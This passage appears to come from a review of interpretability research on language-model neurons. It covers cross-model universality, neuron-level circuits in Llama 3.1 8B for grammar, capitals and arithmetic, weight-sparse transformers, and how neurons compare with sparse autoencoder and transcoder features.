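Here r ranks features by importance, wᵣ is the importance of feature r, sᵣ measures how cleanly some single neuron isolates it, N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, the first improvements in cleanliness are worth the most. If importance falls off as 1/r^β, the best division isolates the most important features and leaves the rest mixed together. The number isolated grows as N^(1/β). The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

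This account assumes superposition, so its good fit to the counts is weak evidence that the remaining neurons are mixtures. It also predicts that features which already have a neuron become cleaner as models grow. Dravid and colleagues tested this in language models by measuring how strongly a neuron's output weights concentrate on a few tokens. In Pythia, concentration rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. That supports the prediction, but the measure would miss a neuron that responds to one clear thing and passes the information to a later layer instead of promoting particular words.

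In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics make up more of the text that most strongly activates Rosetta neurons. One such neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript. To test it, the researchers used its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. They then trained a GPT-2 model on the selected functions and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on new JavaScript.

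| How the functions were chosen | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| By a JavaScript neuron with no counterpart | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| By the Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| By the true labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

An F1 of 0.98 is far above the 0.56 average for GPT-4's best explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in Huang and colleagues' audit. The tests differ, since every item here is computer code and the neuron is only used to rank whole functions. The researchers also picked this one neuron for its response to JavaScript. Still, the result shows that a large language model can have a neuron that tracks one specific category almost perfectly.

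### The 95–99% that do not recur

A neuron can fail the universality test and still respond to meaningful features. Suppose a neuron in one model responds equally to months and chess moves, and its nearest counterpart in another model responds equally to months and recipes. Their responses overlap only on months, so their correlation is about 0.5. Subtracting a baseline of 0.2 leaves 0.3, well under the threshold, even though both models detect months.

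Superposition would produce this result, and there is some evidence that it is common. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) scored how selective each neuron is and found that more selective neurons have closer counterparts in other models. The pattern was clear in vision models and weaker in GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. The language models were tested only on single words, so the test provides little evidence about neurons that depend on context. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work, mostly on vision models, in which separately trained networks learned the same small sets of directions but divided them differently among their neurons. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate such mixtures, but the learned features also vary with the seed.

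A neuron may also lack a counterpart because it is dead and has no activity to match, or because the two models learned different things. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. They found that larger models' predictions became more alike late in training, while smaller models' never did. Agreement was also weaker on rare words than on common ones. Such differences could account for some of the unmatched neurons in GPT-2, but they poorly explain why the share of matched neurons falls in larger models, whose predictions should agree more.

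Gurnee and colleagues take the low percentage as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a model does. That goes a little beyond the data. Low recurrence means that labels written for one model mostly won't carry over to another, but someone auditing a single model needs its neurons to be intelligible whether or not they recur in other models.

The finding is harder to reconcile with Cammarata's judgement that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning. If that is right, either most of those meanings are specific to one training run, or a neuron with one main meaning has enough other activity to spoil the correlation with its counterpart in another model. Researchers could test this directly on the five GPT-2 Medium models. They could judge a random sample of neurons by Cammarata's standard, without knowing which ones recur, and see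 whether those with one main meaning have closer counterparts than the rest.

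## Tracing how Llama 3.1 8B computes an answer, neuron by neuron

A correct label describes what one neuron responds to, but not how the model gets from a question to an answer. Researchers study this by tracing circuits, small sets of units and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Most have built circuits from large components, such as attention heads, or from learned features, because they expected circuits of neurons to be too big to be useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues tested that expectation on Llama 3.1 8B.

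### Scoring a circuit

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in four kinds of unfinished sentence.

| Sentence so far | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each kind, the researchers ranked the model's neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in whether the verb's subject is singular or plural, as in "The parent" and "The parents".

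They measured the model's preference as a margin m, the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over sentences. Two scores then describe a circuit C:

faithfulness = [m(C alone) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(all but C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

The neurons named in brackets keep their own activations, and the experimenter fixes the rest at their averages. Suppose the margin is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every neuron fixed. If the margin is 4.6 when only the circuit's neurons keep their own activations, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If it is 1.4 when all neurons except the circuit's keep theirs, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

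Faithfulness alone would not detect duplication. If Llama had two sets of neurons that could each choose the verb, a circuit containing only one set would get a perfect faithfulness score. But ablating that circuit would hardly change the margin, so its completeness would also be close to 1.

### Neurons instead of output coordinates

Earlier comparisons with learned features had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which are not a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the output weights, which are the neurons themselves. This made circuits about 100 times smaller for similar scores, and the reduction was about the same in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

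The size of the difference makes sense because a neuron's output weights spread its contribution over thousands of coordinates, so a circuit made of coordinates needs many of them to include one neuron's effect.

### Ranking neurons with one backward pass

When Arora and colleagues ranked units with integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. Integrated gradients is also slow. It took 10 backward passes here, each computing the slope of the output with respect to every neuron. They replaced it with RelP (relevance patching), which takes only one pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time and described it in *RelP*.

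The score of a neuron is

score = (activation on this sentence − activation on its partner) × slope of m

RelP computes the slope in a simplified copy of the model that treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. It holds the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step at their values for the current sentence. Swish multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1, and RelP treats σ(x) as constant.

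Freezing σ(x) helps, for example, at x = −1.28, where Swish reaches its lowest point, with an output of about −0.28. The curve is flat there, so its ordinary slope is zero, and multiplying the input by the slope would wrongly imply that x contributes nothing. With σ(x) frozen at 0.22, the slope is 0.22, and −1.28 × 0.22 gives −0.28, the actual output.

Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose both numbers equal x, so the neuron computes x². At x = 3 it outputs 9, but the slope is 6, so input times slope is 18. RelP halves the slope at every such multiplication, which reduces the product to 9. Without this "half rule", a path through ten gated layers would be overcounted by a factor of 1,024.

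Arora and colleagues used the approximation only for the ranking and ran the final tests on the original model, so a bad approximation would produce a worse circuit but wouldn't inflate its score.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also provide direct evidence that RelP ranks components well. They compared its scores with the measured effects of swapping in activations from another input, using sentences in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for a method that uses ordinary slopes. But on a benchmark of circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues' results show RelP tied on average with a method that uses ordinary slopes.

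### About 200 neurons, and many more connections

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement, and the circuits were about as small as those made of learned features. A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice. Two hundred is a tiny fraction of Llama's MLP neurons, so this is strong evidence that a small part of the MLP layers controls the choice of verb form.

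Arora and colleagues also looked at what the neurons respond to, using a 500-unit circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject, the circuit mostly contains neurons from the middle layers that track whether a noun is singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, it contains neurons from the final layers that track the verb's form. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its machine-written explanation from Choi and colleagues mentions words for "qualities or categories", so someone searching the explanations for "plural" could easily miss it.

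A circuit also includes the connections between neurons. To find them, the researchers took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and estimated how much each one affects the output through each later neuron. Keeping about 100,000 of these connections gave a faithfulness just above 0.8. The neurons for choosing between "has" and "have" fit on a few pages, but 100,000 connections are too many for anyone to read.

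The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can trace a contribution from one word to another but can't explain why the model attended to the first word.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example in the paper is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could answer it in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or by using a learned direct link between Dallas and Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already found signs of the two steps in Claude by tracing learned features. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

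They traced contributions to the model's five most likely next tokens and kept each neuron that supplied at least 0.5% of the combined logit. That left 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful explanations and sorted those 23 into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | What one of them responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | various places in Texas |
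| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" in text about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The groups match those from the study of Claude, but Arora and colleagues already knew those groups when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, so the match is less striking than they say. Some of the names also fit loosely. According to the explanations, one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston and the other to places across Texas.

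Steering provides better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number and checked whether the model's top answer changed. It did for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, Llama named the capital of a different state, as it should if it works out the state first and then looks up that state's capital. However, they chose the multiplier separately for each group, from a range as wide as −4 to 4.

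A test of a single neuron avoids that problem. Neuron 8079 in layer 23, on its negative side, belongs to the "say a capital" group. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of the same form. On most of them, changing the activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The question about Dallas never mentions Texas, so Llama must have identified the state along the way. The result doesn't prove that Llama used the state to find the capital, but the effect of the "Texas" neurons suggests that it did.

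The researchers removed twelve neurons from the circuit by hand. These neurons appeared in every dataset and at many positions, so they aren't specific to capitals, but they may still be necessary for the answer. The 23 neurons are an illustrative selection from the circuit, and the paper gives faithfulness scores for the grammar circuits but not for this selection. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that, even for questions this simple, a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

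### Letting a program group the neurons

In a follow-up, *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the work they had done by hand. Their program describes each neuron in a circuit with two lists of numbers. One records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate answer.

The program groups neurons whose lists are similar on both counts. It combines the two similarities a and b as

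similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

and treats negative values as zero. Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 for their inputs and 0.1 for their effects get 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions get zero. This matters for steering, because their effects would cancel if they were in the same group.

These lists capture information that explanations based on nearby text miss. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, activation depended more on tokens further back.

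Language models then write and score descriptions of each group's inputs and effects, much as GPT-4 did for single neurons. On eight groups that people had assembled from the Texas circuit, the models' descriptions of inputs scored 0.77, about the same as a human expert's (0.78). Their descriptions of effects scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert. The program could choose the best of 20 attempts, which probably helped.

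ADAG divided the neurons into 64 groups when it was run on all the questions about capitals. In the Dallas example, Llama originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Silencing a group that ADAG had labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Silencing a "Dallas Texas" group reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect when silenced individually.

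These results resolve much of the worry about hand selection, since nobody chose neurons to fit the expected steps and the program only silenced them. People still chose the number of groups, and the published diagram shows only the 50 strongest connections between them. In another test, steering some of the groups greatly changed how often Llama gave harmful medical advice, so the method isn't limited to quiz questions.

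### Addition with 28 neurons

The grammar and capitals tasks show which neurons matter, but little about how they compute. Addition is easier to check because every step has a right answer. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They looked for neurons that contributed only when the answer had a particular last digit, and found at least one for each of the ten digits. The contribution of one neuron in layer 21 separated sums ending in 1 from all the others almost perfectly. The neuron's explanation describes it as responding to the word "and" before lists. As a control, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by numbers other than 10, and found essentially none except for 2 and 5, which divide 10.

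Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) worked out more of the mechanism in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 (for August) to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of counting around the 12-month cycle.

They showed this by moving information between prompts. They used a training procedure to find a few directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, then copied the part of the vector along those directions from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem, which should make the model answer 14. Across questions about months, these swaps produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Even for questions that Llama had answered wrongly, the right sum appeared in 63% of swaps, so in those cases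 the mistake came after the addition.

The adding happens in the MLP layer of layer 18. To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector d lies along the directions that carry the answer:

ω = length of the part of d along those directions / length of d

Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, had ω above 0.4. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. All the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28, except one for hours.

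Each neuron belongs to a group with its own period, and together the neurons in a group work like a dial. On a dial with period T, a sum n points to an angle of 360° × n / T, and full turns make no difference. The sum 18 + 4 = 22 gives:

| Period | Remainder of 22 | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 2 | 36° |

Each neuron in a group adds its own arrow to the dial, and the arrows sum to one that points at the correct angle. The readings on these four dials are consistent with 2, 22, 42 and so on. Dials with periods of 50 and 100 can distinguish between those numbers.

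A dial with period 100 could in principle represent every sum up to 99 on its own, but it would place 22 and 23 only 3.6° apart. The dial with period 2 places them on opposite sides. It consists of two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When the researchers silenced both, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct sum was even, or even when it was odd.

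The gates help to combine the two numbers. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have a gate that responds to one number and a second set of input weights that responds to the other. One neuron's gate opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second set of weights responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron multiplies the two results, so it responds to combinations of numbers rather than to either number alone.

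This is the most complete account so far of how particular neurons in a large language model compute something, but it covers only one step in one layer, with the rest of the model intact. Feucht and colleagues did not trace how the model turns 14 into February. They probably also missed some neurons with long periods, because most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers. None of the 28 neurons represents a sum alone, so even perfect labels for each one would not reveal the method without the dials.

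### Searching without choosing a task

For every circuit so far, researchers began with a task they had chosen, often because they expected a neat answer. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) began with 10 million varied texts instead. For each text, they found the five neurons per layer that most affected Llama's next-token prediction. They then grouped neurons that were selected together unusually often.

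One group of six neurons, spread across six layers, makes the word after "an" start with a vowel. Without them, Llama's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". When the researchers instead silenced almost all of the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, the predictions after "an" hardly changed. They left four neurons on that are active on most texts. Three of these are among the twelve that Arora and colleagues had removed from their circuits, so the model may still need such neurons even when a diagram leaves them out.

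The six neurons are largely interchangeable, and removing any one of them made almost no difference. In a different group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing just one neuron ruined the prediction.

Shilov and colleagues then measured how much of the model's behaviour such groups cover. On 10.3% of new texts, a group of at most 128 neurons could stand in for at least one layer's MLP neurons, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. When the same group had to do this for at least 12 layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. Most of the groups they classified handle common phrases or make particular words less likely, and few handle retrieval or calculation. They searched only at the last token of each text and could have missed groups for other reasons, so the true coverage may be higher. So far, researchers have found neat circuits like the one for addition for only a small part of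 what Llama does.

### Models trained to have few connections

If ordinary models have too many connections to read, another option is to train a model with fewer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then used pruning to search for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

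One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first MLP layer detects opening quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that even single weights in weight-sparse models often have an understandable role, far more often than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems.

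The circuits may also be readable but unfaithful to what the complete model does. Pruning searches for any small set of parts that gets the right answers when everything else is held constant. Holding thousands of parts constant changes the inputs to the rest, so a neuron could take on a role in the pruned circuit that it doesn't have in the complete model. Parts that normally have opposing effects could also cancel out when held constant. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit badly damages performance, which shows that its parts matter, but not that they work as the diagram suggests. They agree that their ablations are an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one. Arora and colleagues' circuits are less prone to this problem, because they ranked neurons by their contributions in the intact model instead of searching for the best-scoring combination.

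A better check is to use a circuit to predict the complete model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The complete model did close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

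## Neurons compared with learned features

Circuits of neurons in Llama could be about as small as circuits of learned features. This was surprising because earlier comparisons had found learned features much easier to explain than neurons.

### Why researchers moved to learned features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) argued that a language model has better units of analysis than its neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 learned features, according to Anthropic's summary of the work.

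Leaving out one constant offset, a sparse autoencoder computes

fᵢ = ReLU(x · eᵢ + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where x is a vector of the model's activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. The encoder direction eᵢ detects feature i, and the decoder direction dᵢ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. A negative offset bᵢ turns weak matches into zeros. Newer versions keep only the k largest activations (TopK) or zero every activation below a learned threshold (JumpReLU).

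A transcoder uses the same equations, but x is the input to an MLP layer and x̂ has to match the layer's output. The equations are then nearly the same as the MLP layer's, with eᵢ in place of a neuron's input weights and dᵢ in place of its output weights. Researchers can therefore check whether a transcoder feature is a copy of a neuron.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) scored units by the method that Bills and colleagues had used on GPT-2 XL. Learned features scored higher on average than neurons, and also higher than directions found by other ways of decomposing the activations. Transcoder features later scored higher still in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025).

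Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared neurons with learned features on weak activations as well as strong ones. Llama 3.1 70B read 40 passages that activated a unit (a neuron or a feature) and wrote an explanation. It then took two tests using only that explanation. In detection, it judged which whole passages would activate the unit. In fuzzing, it judged whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the unit. Each unit had 100 passages that activated it, spread evenly over its range of activation, and 100 that did not, so guessing scores about 0.5.

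| Units explained | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 32 most active neurons per token, Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Learned features, MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 32 most active neurons per token, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Learned features with explanations of other features | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The neurons in Llama barely beat guessing, even though counting only the 32 most active ones should help them by discarding weak activations, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Llama's autoencoders had the advantage of size, with about 262,000 features each. But on Gemma, an autoencoder with only 16,000 features still scored 0.73 and 0.70, so the number of features explains little of the gap there.

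### What an untrained model scores

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. They also ran some of the tests on a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing about language. The table shows results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Higher scores are better, except for absorption.

| Test | Sparse autoencoder | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Untrained model |
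|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Absorption | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

The explanation test is much like Paulo and colleagues' detection test. The untrained model's score of 0.679 affects how to interpret the other scores. Even an untrained network gives different tokens different vectors, so its units respond to some words more than others, and an explanation can list those words. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe what triggers a unit, but not that the unit reflects anything the model learned.

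Training can account for only the part of a score above 0.679. That part is 0.103 for the sparse autoencoder, 0.093 for the ten most active neurons and 0.031 for all neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same subtraction gives 0.161, 0.151 and 0.095. Most of the autoencoder's lead over neurons thus disappears when weak activations are ignored. The margins of error are far wider than any of these gaps.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that sparse autoencoders trained on random models also yield features that people can interpret.

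These results are hard to reconcile with the near-chance scores that Paulo and colleagues found for Llama's neurons. Ye and colleagues reported a score of 0.807 for the ten most active neurons in the same model. The two tests select passages differently and count different numbers of neurons as active. Paulo and colleagues sampled evenly across the activation range, which probably lowers neurons' scores because neurons are clearest at their strongest activations, but nobody has shown that this explains the whole gap.

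Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept, such as sentiment, from a few units. The untrained model did better on this test than the trained model's ten most active neurons, so the test has the same weakness.

Absorption occurs when a specific feature stops a general one from firing. For example, a feature for words beginning with L may not fire on "lion" because another feature represents "lion". Neurons scored almost perfectly on absorption, but so did the untrained model. A set of units can score well because it has no clean general feature to absorb.

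Sparse autoencoders still scored clearly higher than neurons on correlation removal, which tests whether silencing 20 units stops a classifier from confusing two properties that often occur together, such as gender and profession. In Llama, the autoencoder scored 0.219 and the neurons 0.048. This is a reason to prefer learned features for removing one property without affecting another, although Ye and colleagues found these scores very unstable.

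Neither neurons nor learned features were useful for the harder task of changing one fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing another, such as its continent. The intended fact changed in about 1% of cases or fewer, although other facts almost always stayed the same.

### Reading 50 units from each method without labels

A member of Ye and colleagues' team also read the ten passages that most activated each of 200 units from Gemma 2 2B, without knowing which method had produced each unit. The reader sorted the units into those that respond to surface patterns, such as a particular word, those that respond to a concept, and those with no clear pattern.

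| Source of the 50 units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Neurons and autoencoder features were about equally hard to read. Transcoder features were easier, by a larger margin than chance would easily produce in samples of 50, but mostly because more of them responded to surface patterns. One person, who also helped write the paper, made all the judgments, so the absolute numbers mean little. That reader found no clear pattern in 72% of Gemma's neurons, whereas Cammarata judged that about 70% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning.

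The same reader tried to guess which of the four groups each unit came from. Chance would give 25% accuracy. The guesses were right for 86% of the ordinary neurons but for only 13% to 28% of the other three groups. The reader recognised the neurons by their many small and variable activations rather than by what they responded to. This again suggests that much of the apparent difference between neurons and learned features comes from weak activity, which a simple cutoff removes.

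### Retraining a sparse autoencoder changes its features

Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would reveal the true list of features inside a model. If they did, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed.

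They used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one autoencoder with a different feature in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if it was matched to the same counterpart by both its encoder and decoder directions, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

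Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders had about 131,000 features, the share was 30%. Autoencoders that use an ordinary ReLU shared more features than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders had found more than 90% of features shared in GPT-2. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it.

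A low overlap doesn't prove that the unshared features are false. If a layer had 500,000 real features and each autoencoder found a random 131,000 of them, two autoencoders would share about 26% of their features.

The results for nine seeds don't fit such a lottery, however. If a feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight autoencoders, it would be missing from all of them only about 1.3% of the time (0.58⁸). But about 35% of features appeared in just one autoencoder. There seems to be a core of features that almost every run finds, along with many that only one run finds.

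Those one-off features can still be easy to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in another autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, and the two features' encoder and decoder directions were almost unrelated. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a sparse autoencoder provides one useful way among many to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

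Neurons don't have this problem, because everyone who studies a given model gets the same ones. Most neurons have no counterpart when the model itself is retrained, but that is a different kind of instability, and it could affect learned features too.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski offer an explanation of what the stable core contains. They noticed that circuits built from transcoder features and circuits built from neurons often had matching parts, with similar triggers, connections and effects on the output. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if it points in nearly the same direction as one neuron on both the input and output side:

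cos(e, g + u) > 0.7 and cos(d, v) > 0.7

Here e and d are the feature's encoder and decoder directions, g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and v is its output weights. For the neuron's negative activations, g − u and −v replace g + u and v. Some of the results use a threshold of 0.6.

A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is a much closer match than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. In Gemma 3 4B, whose vectors have 2,560 dimensions, the best-matching of a layer's 10,240 neurons would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08 with a random direction. In most transcoders, the neuron features also form a separate cluster instead of the top end of a continuous range.

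The table covers nine of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, all released by other groups. The first two columns of numbers are for one layer, two-thirds of the way through each model, and use a threshold of 0.6. The last column is an average over the second half of the layers and uses a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Share of features | Share of activations | Share of activations, second half |
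|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.7% | 49.3% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% | 25% |

Neuron features fire far more often than other features, so a small share of the features can make up most of the activity. In Gemma 3 1B, neuron features are 5.9% of the features but account for 57.9% of the activations, so each fires about 22 times as often as the others, on average.

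The paper's main claim is that neuron features make up over half of all activations in late layers. But in the last column, which uses the stricter threshold and averages over half the model, only seven of 13 transcoders pass 50%, and Qwen 3 1.7B reaches only 14%. A fairer summary would be "a quarter to a half or more, in most models."

Neuron features are imperfect copies of their neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they typically fired about a third as often as the neurons did. They mostly keep the neuron's strong activations and drop the weak ones, which is close to what researchers do when they count only the most active neurons.

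Some features, for example, track how many characters a line of text already contains, which helps a model predict line breaks. Researchers first described these features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, the activations of seven of the eight clearest ones rose and fell with the activation of a single neuron.

### Why an earlier study found so little overlap

Ye and colleagues had also compared a transcoder with neurons in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Only 3.2% of the transcoder's features closely matched a neuron, and 66% matched none. They suspected that the transcoder might be creating features that aren't in the model.

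Most of the disagreement arises because Ye and colleagues counted features, whereas the larger figures from Shabalin and Piotrowski are based on counts of activations. The studies also used different thresholds. Ye and colleagues required a cosine above 0.9 for a match and below 0.3 for a mismatch, which left 31% of the features in neither group. Many neuron features would fall between those two thresholds.

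Layer 13 is also only halfway through the model, about where neuron features start to become common. Ye and colleagues' formula also takes the highest cosine rather than the one furthest from zero. It would miss a feature that copies a neuron's negative activations, because such a feature's decoder points away from the neuron's output weights.

The studies agree more closely about which units are easy to interpret. Ye and colleagues could interpret 23 of 50 neurons that had a close match in the transcoder, but only nine of 50 that didn't, so transcoders seem to copy the neurons that are easier to interpret.

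### Whether the other features describe the model

Features that match no neuron could still be real if they combine several neurons that work together. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of this in how the MLP layer responds to small changes in its input. A table called the Jacobian lists these responses. Each entry is the slope of one output coordinate with respect to one input coordinate. The agreement between two such tables A and B is

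alignment = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

If the layer had just two nonzero slopes, 2 and 1, and the transcoder reproduced only the slope of 2, the alignment would be 4 / √(5 × 4), or about 0.89.

A transcoder's table is a sum with one term for each active feature, so the researchers could test groups of features separately. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone each had an alignment of about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Keeping the same number of the layer's most active neurons gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the whole transcoder's in the late layers of the Gemma models.

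This is good evidence that most non-neuron features don't reproduce the layer's response to small changes, but it doesn't show what happens with larger ones. A study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B had mixed results. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same directions as the addition neurons. Of these, 63 closely matched a neuron's output weights and 24 did not. Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, so they consider them artifacts of training. But removing the 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, and removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6%. The 24 evidently matter once the others are gone, which is hard to explain if they are artifacts.

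They also repeated the seed test on transcoders that they trained themselves, again in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Training method and number of features | Recur with another seed | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| TopK, 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| TopK, 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |
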